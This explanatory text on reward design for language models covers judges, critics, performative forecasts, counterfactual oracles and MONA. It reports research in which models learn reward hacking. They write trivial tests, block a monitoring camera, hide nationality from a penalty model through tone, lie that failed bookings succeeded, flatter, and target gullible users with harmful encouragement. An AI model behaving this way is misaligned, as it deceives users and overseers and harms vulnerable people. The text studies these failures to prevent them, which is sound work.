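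Separating answers is useful only if better answers get higher rewards. But in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) argue that wrong rewards are not always harmful. They study a simplified model in which the push that training gives each answer is its probability multiplied by its advantage (its reward minus the average), and they sort errors by their effect on training.

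| Error in the reward | Usual effect |
|---|---|
| A bad answer gets more than the best answer | Harmful, since it can cause reward hacking |
| A common bad answer gets a middling reward | Harmful, since it can slow training |
| An answer other than the best gets the wrong reward, but still less than the average | Little effect |
| An answer that the generator almost never writes gets the wrong reward | Little effect |
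| A common, middling answer gets a low reward | Can speed up training |

To see how an error can help, suppose the coach driver's chatbot can give three kinds of reply. A correct reply that also says where to look in the leaflet has a true value of 1, a plain correct reply has 0.8, and a wrong reply has −1. The values, but not the coach driver, come from an example by Shang and colleagues. At the start, the chatbot gives the best reply 1% of the time and the plain correct reply 30% of the time. Many different wrong replies make up the remaining 69%.

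If the rewards equal the true values, the average reward is −0.44. The push on the best reply is 0.01 × 1.44, or about 0.014, and the push on the plain reply is 0.3 × 1.24, or about 0.37. The plain reply gets a push 26 times as strong because it is so much more common. The chatbot comes to give the plain reply nearly always, and the best reply becomes even rarer. The average reward is then close to 0.8, so the best reply has an advantage of only 0.2. Its probability is also tiny, so progress almost stops.

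Suppose an overly strict judge also gives the plain reply −1. The average falls to −0.98, and only the best reply has a positive advantage. Its push is 0.01 × 1.98, or about 0.02, and it steadily becomes more common. Shang and colleagues prove that the time this saves can be arbitrarily large if the best reply is rare enough at the start.

This result assumes that the training software calculates the exact average over every possible reply, but in practice it samples a few. A reply with a 1% chance appears in only about 8% of groups of eight, and under the strict judge all the other groups would be ties, from which the model would learn nothing. The result also assumes that making one reply more likely does not directly make another more likely. The plain reply and the best reply have a lot in common, so learning the plain one might well be a step towards the best one. Shang and colleagues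 find that middling answers are less of an obstacle when they resemble the best answer.

Shang and colleagues showed that the problem can occur in a real model. They trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on prompts with two formal requirements, such as starting the response with a verb. One reward gave 0.5 for each requirement the response met, and the other gave 1 for meeting both and 0 otherwise. When the model already met one requirement much more often than the other, partial credit could lead it to learn only the easier one, while the all-or-nothing reward could teach it both. When the two requirements were about equally easy for the model, both rewards tended to work. In some cases, though, partial credit taught both requirements quickly and the all-or-nothing reward failed.

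Finer scores are therefore not always better. They are most useful when the generator hardly ever produces a fully satisfactory answer, because an all-or-nothing reward would then give every answer in most groups the same score. Once the generator produces some fully satisfactory answers, partial credit may lead it to produce partly satisfactory ones instead.

The theorem guarantees that an error about an answer has little effect only if the answer is rare enough at the start of training, and the longer training lasts, the rarer it must be. This is consistent with the late collapse of RLME, in which a rare trick had time to become common.

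Shang and colleagues used their categories to design a better accuracy measure, which ignores a ranking error if the judge gives the worse answers less than the generator's average reward. They trained four language models with 13 reward models each and checked which measure best predicted how much the language models improved. The new measure usually did better than ordinary accuracy, but its correlation with improvement was still below 0.4 and sometimes negative. There seems to be no reliable way to tell how well a judge will train a model without trying it.

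### Selecting and revising answers

A judge can also improve answers without any training. Zhang and colleagues had two generators each write between 4 and 40 answers to a question, and a judge scored each answer from 0 to 100. The judges were the larger judge from the training experiments and a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model. The highest-scoring answer was better on average than a single answer in all 32 combinations of generator, judge, subject and number of answers. The mean gain rose from 7.8 points with 4 answers to 17.2 with 40.

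Selection tolerates more errors in a judge's verdicts than training does. The gaps between scores and the order of the poor answers don't matter, as long as the judge ranks a good answer first. The drawback is the recurring cost of generating 40 answers for every question a user asks.

The researchers also used the judges to guide revisions. The judge read an answer and its rubric, and chose up to three kinds of improvement from a fixed list of eight. It then wrote feedback without seeing the rubric at that stage, and the generator revised its answer once. The average score rose by 1.1 to 22.8 points in all eight combinations. The Qwen judge's feedback always helped more.

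Results were mixed for beam search, in which the generator writes an answer in stages and the judge decides which unfinished versions to continue. With the Qwen judge and 20 continuations at each stage, the smaller generator's score on medical questions rose from 26.4 to 52.3. But the larger generator's score on science questions fell from 55.1 to 45.7 with 4 continuations, and recovered only to 54.8 with 20. It is probably harder to judge where an unfinished answer is heading than to judge a finished one.

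These gains may be larger than a designer could expect elsewhere, because the judges used the same rubrics as the final grader. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Judges as Evaluators*, found much smaller gains when judges had only general instructions. Their benchmark, JETTS, tested ten judges with 7 to 70 billion parameters on mathematics, programming and following instructions. For each question, a generator wrote its most likely answer and nine others, and the judge chose one. The researchers measured the judge's helpfulness as

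h = (judge's choice − most likely answer) / (best possible choice − most likely answer)

Each term is the average performance of the answers chosen in that way. Always choosing the most likely answer gives a helpfulness of 0, and always choosing the best gives 1. The most helpful judge averaged 0.18, and four of the ten were below 0. If the most likely answers were right 60% of the time and perfect choices 80% of the time, a helpfulness of 0.18 would raise accuracy to only 63.6%. On two sets of mathematics problems, no judge reliably did better than choosing the answer that appeared most often.

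Ties were a problem here too, because judges who rated answers one at a time from 1 to 5 often gave several the top mark. Results could range from very poor to nearly perfect depending on which of the tied answers the software picked. Comparing answers in pairs usually worked better, but ten answers require 45 comparisons.

Accuracy on a standard test was again a poor predictor of a judge's helpfulness. On RewardBench, a widely used test of judges, the 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions of one judge differ by about 4 percentage points, but their helpfulness in JETTS was 0.04 and 0.18 respectively. Zhou and colleagues point out that RewardBench pairs answers from different models, so a judge can often pick the right one by its style. In JETTS, as in GRPO, all the answers come from the same model, and the judge has to find differences in substance.

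### Critiques from judges trained to judge

The JETTS results were worse for revision. Six of the judges could write critiques, which generators could use to revise an answer up to nine times. On average, none of the six produced better results than both simpler alternatives, which were keeping the most likely answer and choosing from ten samples. Zhou and colleagues read critiques from more than 100 revisions and found that judges often praised the presentation of wrong answers or complained about minor style issues in right ones. Some of those complaints led the generator to make a right answer wrong.

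A judge trained only to give correct verdicts can still write useful critiques. In *CompassJudger-2*, Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2025) trained a seven-billion-parameter judge with a reward for choosing the better of two answers. They used its critiques to revise answers from three other models on three benchmarks, and all nine scores improved, most of them slightly. Critiques from RISE-Judge, another judge of the same size, lowered six of the nine scores.

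CompassJudger-2 and RISE-Judge scored similarly on RewardBench, at 91.0% and 88.2%. On JudgeBench, which tests whether a judge can recognise factually and logically correct answers, they scored 63.1% and 40.5%. Accuracy may therefore be a better guide to useful criticism when the test requires the judge to understand what is wrong with an answer, but two judges are too few to establish this.

### Critics rewarded for the revision

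A more direct approach is to reward a critic for the quality of the revised answer. Xie, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning*, did this for programming with a method called CTRL:

1. A generator writes a program for a given problem.
2. The critic writes several critiques of the program, each with suggestions and a verdict of correct or incorrect.
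3. The generator writes a revised program from each critique.
4. A critique earns 1 if its revised program passes all the tests for the problem, and 0 if it does not.
5. GRPO compares the rewards and makes the more successful critiques more likely.

The generator does not change during this stage. Before this stage, the critic learned to imitate critiques that a model had written with access to the test results. The table compares the critic before training, after imitation and after reinforcement learning, on a set of hard competition problems. The judging score (F1) combines missed errors and false alarms, and 100 is perfect. The other columns are percentages of all problems. The generator solved 7.9% of the problems before any revision.

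| Critic | Judging score | Programs repaired | Programs broken | Solved after revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 61.2 | 2.3% | 1.8% | 8.4% |
| After imitation | 68.6 | 3.5% | 3.0% | 8.4% |
| After reinforcement learning | 69.1 | 4.7% | 0.9% | 11.8% |

Imitation made the critic a much better judge, but its critiques were no more useful overall. They repaired more programs but also broke 38% of those that had been correct. Reinforcement learning reduced that share to 11% and increased the number of programs repaired. It barely changed the critic's judging score, so a developer comparing the two critics by that score alone would have seen almost no difference.

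Three rounds of critique and revision raised the share of problems solved to 15.2%. The critiques also helped GPT-4o, a stronger generator that the critic had not trained with, so the critic had not just learned to prompt one particular model.

CTRL depends on tests, which most kinds of writing do not have. Yu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement*, used a judge's preferences instead. Their method, RCO, covers conversation, summaries, question answering, mathematics and programming. The critic writes four critiques of each draft, and the model that wrote the draft makes five revisions from each critique. A judge model then compares each revision with the draft twice, with the order reversed the second time. The reward for a critique c is its *critique utility*:

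CU(c) = (1/10) Σ sᵢ

Each sᵢ is the result of one comparison. It is 1 if the judge picks the revision, 0.5 for a tie, and 0 if the judge picks the draft. A critique with six wins, two ties and two losses has a utility of 0.7.

Yu and colleagues then train the critic on this fixed collection of critiques. Training aims to make the probability of each critique proportional to p(c) × exp(CU(c)/β), where p(c) is its probability before training and β controls how far the critic may change. If β were 0.5, for example, the ratio of the probability of a critique with a utility of 0.9 to that of one with a utility of 0.4 would become 2.7 times what it was before training.

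For comparison, they trained other critics on the same judge model's preferences between the critiques themselves. The table gives the results for critics based on an eight-billion-parameter Llama model. GPT-4 judged whether the revisions were better than the drafts. The last three columns show accuracy after revision on two sets of mathematics problems, and accuracy on RewardBench.

| Critic | Revisions preferred to drafts | School mathematics | Competition mathematics | RewardBench |
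|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 75.8% | 58.1% | 25.4% | 69.7% |
| Trained on preferred critiques | 72.9% | 60.8% | 21.9% | 65.6% |
| Trained on revisions (RCO) | 84.3% | 71.0% | 32.3% | 77.6% |

The original drafts were right on 42.1% of the school problems and 17.1% of the competition problems, so even the untrained critic helped. Training on preferred critiques had mixed effects, but training on revisions improved every result. It also made the critic a better judge on RewardBench, although RCO does not train it to choose between answers. A critic's usefulness and accuracy can evidently improve together, at least when it has to find real faults to earn its reward.

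Human raters compared the two trained critics on 200 drafts, preferring the RCO critique in 38.0% of cases and the other critique in 29.5%. The gap was wider for the revisions, at 47.5% to 27.0%. The critics trained on preferred critiques tended to write thorough analyses with vague suggestions, which may look impressive but give the generator little guidance. Buçinca and colleagues similarly found that people preferred the kind of explanation that was less helpful for catching errors.

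RCO was not very sensitive to the choice of judge model. Yu and colleagues got utilities between 82% and 84% with every judge they tried except one weak one, and the judge that was most accurate on RewardBench did not produce the best critic.

### How a critic could game its reward

RCO's reward depends on a judge's preference, so the critic can exploit the judge through the generator. If the judge favours long and confident answers, the critic can raise its reward by always advising the generator to add detail and remove doubts. The improvement on mathematics problems is good evidence that the critics learned more than this, because those problems have known answers. For conversation and summaries, the only evidence is the preferences of GPT-4 and people, who can both be fooled.

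Critique utility also measures how often a revision is better, not how much better it is. Suppose the chatbot's draft wrongly tells the coach driver that his tablet never causes drowsiness. One critique asks for a friendlier tone, and the judge slightly prefers the revision every time, so its utility is 1. A second critique points out the mistake. The generator corrects it in four of five revisions but makes the draft worse in the fifth, so its utility is 0.8. Training would favour the first critique, even though the second would help the driver far more. Scoring each revision by its value to the driver would fix this, but the designer would need to know that value.

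CTRL's tests are harder to exploit than a judge, but they cover only some of the inputs a program might receive. A critic could learn to suggest shortcuts that pass typical tests but fail on other inputs. It could also write out the corrected program in full, and the reward would then mostly measure the critic's own programming ability. Somebody who just wants a working program would not mind, but a student who wants to understand the mistake might learn very little.

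Neither reward depends on whether the critique is true. If the generator revises its draft better when a critic calls it worthless, a critic that exaggerates will get more reward than one that accurately describes a small mistake. A critique could also point to the wrong line and still lead to a rewrite that happens to fix the real error. This does no harm if the critique is only used by a model to revise the draft, but it could mislead a person who reads the critique to decide whether to trust the original program. A designer could partly guard against this by also rewarding the critic when its verdict of correct or incorrect matches the test results. That would make the verdict more reliable, but the reasons given for it could still be false.

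## The incentive to influence the people who use the answers

When a model's reward depends on people's reactions, the model can raise it by giving them better answers or by changing the people, for example by altering what they believe or how they judge the result. The training algorithm only compares rewards, so it reinforces whichever works.

Suppose the coach driver rates the chatbot from 1 to 5 the morning after his journey, when he knows how the night went. As before, there is an 80% chance that the tablet will not make him drowsy. If the chatbot accurately tells him this, he rings the pharmacist, waits on hold and gives the chatbot a 4. If the chatbot misleads him by saying that the tablet is perfectly safe, he takes the tablet. He then gives a 5 if he stays alert. If he feels drowsy, he will probably still get home, blame a bad night's sleep and give a 3. The misleading reply gets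 an average rating of 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 3 = 4.6, higher than the accurate reply's 4, although acting on the misleading reply is worth −1.0 to him and acting on the accurate one is worth 0.

The chatbot could score higher still by mentioning that everybody feels sleepy at three in the morning. If this persuades him to give a 5 even after a drowsy drive, the average rises to 5. The extra sentence may well be true, but it raises the reward by making him a worse judge of the advice.

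### Training a chatbot on its users' ratings

Companies have good reasons to train on users' ratings, which are free to collect and reflect what customers like. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested what such training might teach a model. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model with safety training. Other language models played the users and rated its replies from 1 to 10. After each round, the researchers trained the model to imitate the top-rated sixteenth of the conversations and avoid the bottom sixteenth.

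| Conversation | What the simulated users rated highly | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| A user wants to drink, gamble or steal | Encouragement | To encourage the user, sometimes with practical tips |
| A user wants to book a ticket, but the booking system returns an error that the user cannot see | Replies that did not mention the error | To claim that the booking had worked, or to avoid the subject |
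| A user is unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking | Conversations in which they went ahead and enjoyed it | To leave out the risks, so that more users went ahead |
| A user asks about politics | Agreement | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds, although the original model had almost always behaved well, except in some conversations about risky choices. One trained model told a pharmacist with a gambling habit that selling her pharmacy's medication was "more like a temporary loan". Models from Google's Gemma 2 family, with up to 27 billion parameters, also became much more harmful.

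The researchers designed the simulated users to reward bad behaviour, so the experiment cannot show how often real users would reward it. They admit that some details are unrealistic, such as harmful choices that reliably turn out well. Liang and colleagues' 2025 experiment with real people supports part of the result, since shoppers gave good first ratings to a chatbot that left 64% of them with regrets.

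### Finding the users who can be misled

Most people who ask for help with gambling probably do not want encouragement to gamble. Williams and colleagues therefore repeated the therapy experiment with a population in which only some users rewarded encouragement. Each user had a short profile, which described the users who rewarded encouragement as gullible or dependent on the chatbot. Even when these users made up only 2% of the population, the model learned to encourage them while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

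A model can raise its average rating by treating gullible users differently. Suppose 2% of users are gullible and rate encouragement 9 and honest advice 5, while everyone else rates encouragement 2 and honest advice 8. If the model treats everyone alike, honest advice averages 7.94 and encouragement 2.14. If it can recognise the gullible users, it can encourage them and advise the rest honestly, for an average of 8.02. A developer watching the average would hardly notice the rise of 0.08, but the gullible users would be getting harmful advice every time.

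The model could identify users who rewarded encouragement even when their profiles didn't mention gullibility. In one version, the only clue was that these users liked red and the others liked blue. The model learned to use this clue faster than it had learned to look for gullible users. In another version, the two groups began with identical profiles and messages, and the model had to tell them apart from the conversation. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with users who rewarded encouragement and 20% of conversations with the others.

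Giving a model information about its users has a serious drawback. To warn somebody properly, a chatbot needs information about him, such as that he drives a coach at night. But if its reward is based on ratings, it could also learn which drivers give top marks for false reassurance. Williams and colleagues point out that paid raters are safer in this respect because the model usually has no information about the person who will rate its answer.

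### Why the safeguards fell short

The researchers first tried mixing ordinary safety examples into the training data. Even when these made up 75% of the data, the model in the therapy conversations remained nearly as harmful. Its scores on public tests for flattery and toxic language improved, though, so a developer relying on those tests could have concluded that the safeguard had worked. The tests were poor at detecting the problem anyway, since the trained model scored about the same as the original when only 2% of users rewarded encouragement.

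They also had GPT-4o mini read the conversations and remove harmful ones before training. This often helped, but no version of the filter worked well everywhere. In the booking conversations, the model stopped claiming that failed bookings had succeeded and instead started talking users out of booking, for example by questioning whether they should travel given the weather. Although the filter had full access to the hidden errors and an explicit warning about concealing them, it often missed this subtler behaviour.

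When the researchers asked a trained model to reason privately before replying, it almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user. This reasoning may not reflect how the model chose its reply, but an overseer who read it would find a well-meaning explanation more often than an open plan to manipulate someone.

### When the reward is an impression of the outcome

The booking experiment is one case of a more general problem, which is that the person giving the reward sees only part of what happened. Scott Emmons analysed this problem mathematically with four colleagues. In the AXRP podcast episode *RLHF Problems with Scott Emmons*, he illustrates it with memories of cleaning the house as a child. He could impress his parents by sweeping the dirt under the couch, or by carrying the broom through the living room while they watched television there, so that they would see him working.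 Emmons and his colleagues call the first strategy *deceptive inflation* and the second *overjustification*.

The person's impression of an outcome equals its true value plus any overestimate, minus any underestimate. Suppose a model maximises this impression, but its behaviour has a lower true value than the best possible behaviour. Its behaviour must still make at least as good an impression, so it must produce a larger overestimate than the best behaviour would, a smaller underestimate, or both.

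An honest model might also reduce an underestimate, but doing so is a fault when it makes the result worse, as when a chatbot puts three paragraphs about how carefully it checked the leaflet before the warning about driving. The interviewer, Daniel Filan, suggests that a somewhat worse result could be acceptable if the explanation helps people understand what an AI system is doing.

### Forecasts that change what they predict

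Influence can increase the reward even when the reward depends on a measured fact rather than anyone's opinion. Proper scoring rules reward honest probabilities only if the forecast does not affect the event. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) notes that a 1956 paper stated this condition explicitly and that most later work has assumed it. A forecast that affects the event is called *performative*.

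Suppose someone asks a chatbot how likely she is to sleep well tonight. Worrying about sleep keeps her awake, so a more optimistic forecast improves her chances. Let her true chance be 0.42 + 0.4q if the chatbot states a probability q. The only accurate forecast is 70%, because 0.42 + 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.7. Its average penalty under the Brier score is 0.21. If the chatbot says 100% instead, her chance rises to 82% and the average penalty falls to 0.18, so the chatbot scores better by exaggerating.

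She might not mind this, but a worse sleeper would. If his chance is 0.18 + 0.4q, the accurate forecast is 30%, again with a penalty of 0.21. The chatbot now scores best by saying 0%, which lowers his chance to 18% and the penalty to 0.18. In both cases, the chatbot gains by making the outcome more predictable, whether or not that is good for the person.

In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) define a *fixed point* as a forecast that matches the chance of the event once the forecast has been made. They prove that, under fairly mild assumptions, the forecast with the best expected score is almost never a fixed point. Under the Brier score, the error in a yes-or-no forecast is at most half the strength of the influence. For both sleepers, this limit is 0.2 and the actual error is 0.18. In the paper's simulations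 of 948 random cases with five possible outcomes, the average distance between the best-scoring forecast and the true probabilities was 0.10, which is large enough to mislead some users.

Choosing a different scoring rule helps only a little. For yes-or-no events with limited influence, a designer can make the error as small as desired, but the rule must then penalize mistakes at some probabilities exponentially more than mistakes at others. With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small. In *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, Chan (2022) constructs rules that discourage manipulation of yes-or-no events, in a model that includes audits.

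Changing the training method is more promising. The software can treat the chance of the event as fixed while it adjusts the forecast, then measure the chance again. For the first sleeper, a forecast of 50% gives a true chance of 62%, so the next forecast is 62%. That forecast gives a chance of 66.8%, and the forecasts gradually approach 70%. This method doesn't reward the model for changing how well she sleeps.

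An accurate forecast can still do harm. In an example by Oesterheld and colleagues, a newspaper publishes a forecast of a bank run, and readers use it to decide whether to withdraw their money. Forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would all be accurate. With their formula for the readers' reaction, training that starts from a forecast of 50% settles at 10%, while training that starts from 70% settles at 90%. The bank's survival could therefore depend on an arbitrary starting value.

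### Scoring answers that nobody reads

Stuart Armstrong and Xavier O'Rorke proposed a more drastic solution in 2017, the *counterfactual oracle*. For each question, a random draw decides whether anyone will see the system's answer. If nobody sees it, the software later compares the answer with what happened and gives a reward. If somebody does see it, the reward is a constant, such as 0. With a probability ε of hiding the answer, the expected reward is

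ε × E[score of the answer when nobody reads it]

An answer cannot influence people who never see it, so the system's best strategy is to predict what would happen without the answer. In the bank example, it would predict the chance of a run if the newspaper printed nothing. Readers who see the forecast may act in ways that make it wrong, but the system has no reason to choose a forecast for its effect on them.

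If the software hides 1% of answers, only one question in 100 produces a useful reward, but hiding half of them would leave half of the users without an answer. The method also depends on answers not affecting later questions. If an answer people read on Monday changes what happens on Tuesday, a system trained to maximise its total reward could use that answer to make Tuesday's hidden question easier.

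The score has a more basic drawback as a reward meant to reflect how answers are used. It measures accuracy in a world where nobody uses the answer, so it cannot measure whether readers understand the answer or benefit from it. The coach driver needs to know which choice is safer, but he would get a prediction of how his night would go without advice.

### Paying an adviser whose advice is followed

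The purpose of recommending an action is to influence what happens. In *Decision Scoring Rules*, Oesterheld and Conitzer ask how to pay an adviser so that this influence is good for the client. They assume that the client always follows the recommendation, sees only the outcome of the chosen action, and can measure how good that outcome is. The adviser cares only about the payment.

Rewarding an adviser for accurate predictions does not ensure good advice. Suppose one hay-fever spray relieves 80% of people and another does nothing. An honest prediction has an average Brier penalty of 0.16 for the first spray and 0 for the second, which is certain to fail, so the adviser would recommend the useless spray.

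Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that a payment scheme can strictly reward only two things about the recommended action without distorting the advice. These are choosing the best action and honestly stating its expected utility. Paying for accurate predictions of anything else, such as the chance of a particular side effect, would give the adviser a reason to prefer predictable actions. (Their full result also allows for information that only the client has.)

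They show that every scheme that works amounts to giving or selling the adviser shares in the client's result. A fixed share is enough to make the adviser recommend the best action. To find out how good the adviser expects it to be, the client can offer more shares at rising prices. One example is

payment = m·y − m²/2

where m is the expected utility that the adviser states and y is the utility that the client actually gets. If the true expected utility is μ, the average payment is m·μ − m²/2, which is highest when m equals μ. It then comes to μ²/2, so an action with a higher expected utility also pays more, as long as utilities are not negative. With relief worth 1, the good spray pays 0.32 on average and the useless one pays 0. The adviser must never hold a negative number of shares, because the client's failure would then be profitable.

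RLCR's reward is exactly twice this payment if the "action" is giving an answer and the utility c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The reward, c − (q − c)², simplifies to 2qc − q² because c² equals c. Without its reward for correctness, RLCR would make a deliberate mistake as attractive as the useless spray.

Other schemes can elicit more information by changing the assumptions. In *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (2014), Chen, Kash and colleagues show that a client can get honest predictions about every action by choosing among the actions at random, with some chance of taking each one. The client divides each score by the probability of the action taken, so a prediction about an action with a 1% chance counts 100 times as much when it is tested. But under this scheme, the coach driver would occasionally have to take a tablet he had good reason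 to think was dangerous.

*Beyond Self-Resolution* (2026) lists several more schemes. Boutilier's *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2011) covers advisers who have their own stake in the decision, a case Oesterheld and Conitzer rule out. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) proposes a zero-sum game between several advisers, in which each gains only what the others lose. In equilibrium, the client can then choose the best action without randomising.

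Shares align the adviser's interests with the client's only as far as y measures what the client cares about. If y is the driver's rating, the adviser owns shares in that rating and so profits from the remark about everyone feeling sleepy at three in the morning. The theorem takes the utility of each outcome as given, so it does not cover advice that changes how the client measures success.

### Judging usefulness in advance

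Another option is to keep later outcomes out of the reward. An overseer reads each answer before anyone has acted on it and judges how useful it is likely to be, and the reward is based on that judgement.

An early version of this idea comes from *iterated amplification*, a proposal by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano. Many copies of a model work together on a question so that they can do better than one copy could. The group's output then helps train a better model, and copies of that model form the next group. *Reinforcement Learning in the Iterated Amplification Framework* (William_S, 2019) describes a variant in which the group acts as the overseer and grades sampled answers by answering "How good is answer X to Y?" Training then makes each sampled answer more likely in proportion to its grade.

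This resembles RLME with a stronger evaluator and a broader question. In the discussion below the post, Rohin Shah points out that the training maximises only the immediate reward, whereas reinforcement learning usually maximises the sum of rewards over time. A chatbot trained this way would therefore get no reward for a favourable rating given the next morning.

Wei Dai objects in the same discussion that if the overseer has any weakness, long training will eventually produce an answer that exploits it, and will then make that answer more common. William_S agrees, but hopes the overseer could keep up by spending more computation on each new answer, or by rejecting some good answers to be safe. The collapse of RLME in long training runs suggests that Wei Dai was right to worry, although RLME's evaluators were much weaker than the overseers in this proposal.

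### MONA

Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind developed the idea for tasks with several steps. Their method is called myopic optimization with non-myopic approval. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a step gets credit for its own reward and for all the rewards that follow. In Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, the reward for a step is

r = rᴵ + rᴬ

where rᴵ is the immediate reward and rᴬ is the overseer's estimate of how much the step will help later on. Training ignores what actually happens afterwards.

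In the first MONA experiment, a small Gemini model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote a program to pass them. The reward for the tests depended on whether they were correct, but not on whether they covered the whole problem. Suppose that thorough tests and easy tests both earn 1, and that the program then earns 0.6 on thorough tests and 1 on easy ones. Ordinary training adds the two rewards, so the model has an incentive to write easy tests, which earn a total of 2 rather than 1.6. MONA leaves the program's reward out when it trains the model to write tests, so both kinds of test earn 1 and the model has no incentive to choose either.

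The real models behaved much as this calculation suggests. With ordinary training, the model learned to write tests that all had the same correct output, and then wrote programs that passed them without solving the problem. The model trained with MONA earned a lower measured reward, but its programs did better on a separate set of high-quality tests. Both methods used the same rewards for each step.

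In the second experiment, the model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then used only the rewritten version to decide whether to approve the loan. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. A second model penalised any mention of nationality. With ordinary training, the model avoided the penalty by conveying nationality through the tone of its summary. It described an English applicant's finances more negatively than a Welsh applicant's identical figures, then rejected the English applicant. With MONA, the model scored about as well as it could without using nationality, and changing the nationality made no difference to its decisions.

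The penalty may have had little to do with the hiding. In one run, the researchers accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality, and the model still hid it. They think the model was already reluctant to mention nationality before training.

The third experiment used a grid in which a program had to push one box into a hole. A camera ended the task when it detected a box going in, so a program could earn more by blocking the camera with one box, pushing a second box in, and then pushing in the first. Programs trained to plan far enough ahead learned to do this, but programs trained with MONA did not. When the researchers made the overseer's estimates less accurate, a program sometimes had to plan a few steps ahead to solve the task at all, but it could still do so without learning to block the camera.

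These are good demonstrations of the mechanism, but the tasks were artificial and the two that used language models had only two steps. The researchers also told the programming model to act as a "bad programmer" at the start, to leave room for improvement, and they think this may have affected what it learned.

### The cost of ignoring outcomes

Training with MONA almost always produces less measured reward than ordinary training, because it does not optimise for the total. Some of the lost reward would have come from cheating, but some may reflect real quality. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a move by AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, in its 2016 match against Lee Sedol. The move looked like a mistake to top players but turned out to be brilliant. An overseer would probably not have approved it in advance, so a program trained with MONA would have had difficulty learning it.

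The drawback of MONA is smaller when a good step is easy to recognise. For example, most overseers will see why the chatbot asks the person with hay fever whether they are driving tonight. The researchers still did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, because they thought developers could detect and correct most reward hacking. They proposed it for future systems whose strategies people may be unable to follow.

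Showing the overseer what would happen next, to improve its estimates, can bring the problem back. In another version of the loan experiment, the researchers based the approval for each summary on the decision that a frozen copy of the model made after reading it. The model being trained again learned to hide the nationality in the summary's tone, because the frozen copy responded to that tone. For the same reason, the researchers object to hindsight feedback such as RLHS, which shows an evaluator the simulated outcome. They would rather judge steps in advance and find other ways to prevent flattery within a single reply.

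This leaves a large gap for other methods to fill. The therapy conversations in Williams and colleagues' study were only one reply long, so ignoring later rewards would not have changed what the model learned from its users' ratings. The table compares the incentives under each design.

| Source of the reward | Influence that no longer pays | Influence that can still pay |
|---|---|---|
| Users' ratings | None | Anything that makes users give higher ratings |
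| Accuracy of answers that nobody reads | Changing the predicted event through readers of the same answer | Using one answer to make later questions easier |
| Shares in the client's result | Recommending a bad action because it is predictable | Changing how the client measures the result |
| An overseer's approval in advance, as in MONA | Setting up higher rewards at later steps | Persuading the overseer that a step is useful |

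Persuading the overseer is usually harder than persuading the user. An overseer can see errors that the user cannot and isn't hoping to hear that the tablet is safe, and the model may have no information about the overseer. But GPT-4o mini had some of these advantages when it filtered the booking conversations, and the model still produced replies that passed the filter.

The overseer also has to predict what the user will do. If it wrongly predicts that drivers will always follow advice to check the leaflet, it will keep approving replies that refer them to the leaflet instead of giving the warning, and any resulting accidents will not lower the reward. A designer could correct such mistakes by training the overseer on records of what happened to earlier users. But if those records consist of satisfaction ratings, the overseer will learn to approve false reassurance too.

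## The case for a reward that ignores use

Many rewards that depend on how answers are used require data about people, and some give a model an incentive to influence those people. A plain reward for correctness avoids both problems. It may also serve more users, do less damage to a model's other abilities and make training more stable, although the evidence for these advantages varies.

### One prediction for many decisions

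A correct train timetable helps commuters, tourists and station staff, even if the person who compiled it never asked them what they needed. By the same reasoning, a designer who doesn't know how people will use a model's answers should reward accuracy and leave the decisions to them.

The clearest test of this argument comes from research on business decisions. A firm can fit a forecasting model to past data as closely as possible, then take the action that looks best under the model's forecasts. With *decision-focused learning*, it instead chooses the version of the model whose recommended actions would have cost the least on that data.

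*Estimate-Then-Optimize versus Integrated-Estimation-Optimization versus Sample Average Approximation* (Elmachtoub, Lam and colleagues, 2023) compares these methods mathematically for large amounts of data. Fitting first is better if the model is *well specified*, meaning that some version of it matches exactly how the data arise. Its average loss is then no larger than that of decision-focused learning, and its chance of a loss above any given size is no higher. If no version matches, decision-focused learning does at least as well with enough data, because it favours the version whose errors harm the decision least.

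Suppose a pharmacist orders boxes of hay-fever tablets every morning. Each unsold box costs 1 and each box short costs 5, as in the experiments by Elmachtoub and colleagues. The best order is then one that meets demand on five days out of six. Daily demand follows a bell curve with an average of 100. The pharmacist's model is a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10, which puts the best order 9.7 boxes above the average. He has to estimate the average from past sales.

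If he fits the model first, he sets its average to the average of his records. With decision-focused learning, he sets it so that the recommended order would have been enough on five sixths of the recorded days. The table gives the approximate extra cost per day, compared with the best possible order.

| True standard deviation | Days of records | Fitting first | Decision-focused |
|---|---|---|---|
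| 10, as the model assumes | 50 | 0.15 | 0.33 |
| 10, as the model assumes | Unlimited | 0 | 0 |
| 20 | 50 | 4.5 | 0.7 |
| 20 | Unlimited | 4.0 | 0 |

When the model is right, both methods work well, since even the best possible order costs about 15 a day. When the true standard deviation is 20, the best order is about 119 boxes. Fitting first finds the correct average but leads to an order of about 110 boxes, however many records the pharmacist has. Decision-focused learning wrongly sets the average at about 110, and this error leads it to recommend the best order.

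The wrong average could mislead anyone else who used the model. Suppose a second pharmacist has the same demand but loses 1 for each box too many or too few, so her best order is 100. She would order 100 if she used the model fitted to the data. With the decision-focused model she would order about 110, which adds 1.8 a day to her losses. Accuracy has an advantage as a goal here, because training a model for one use made it worse for another.

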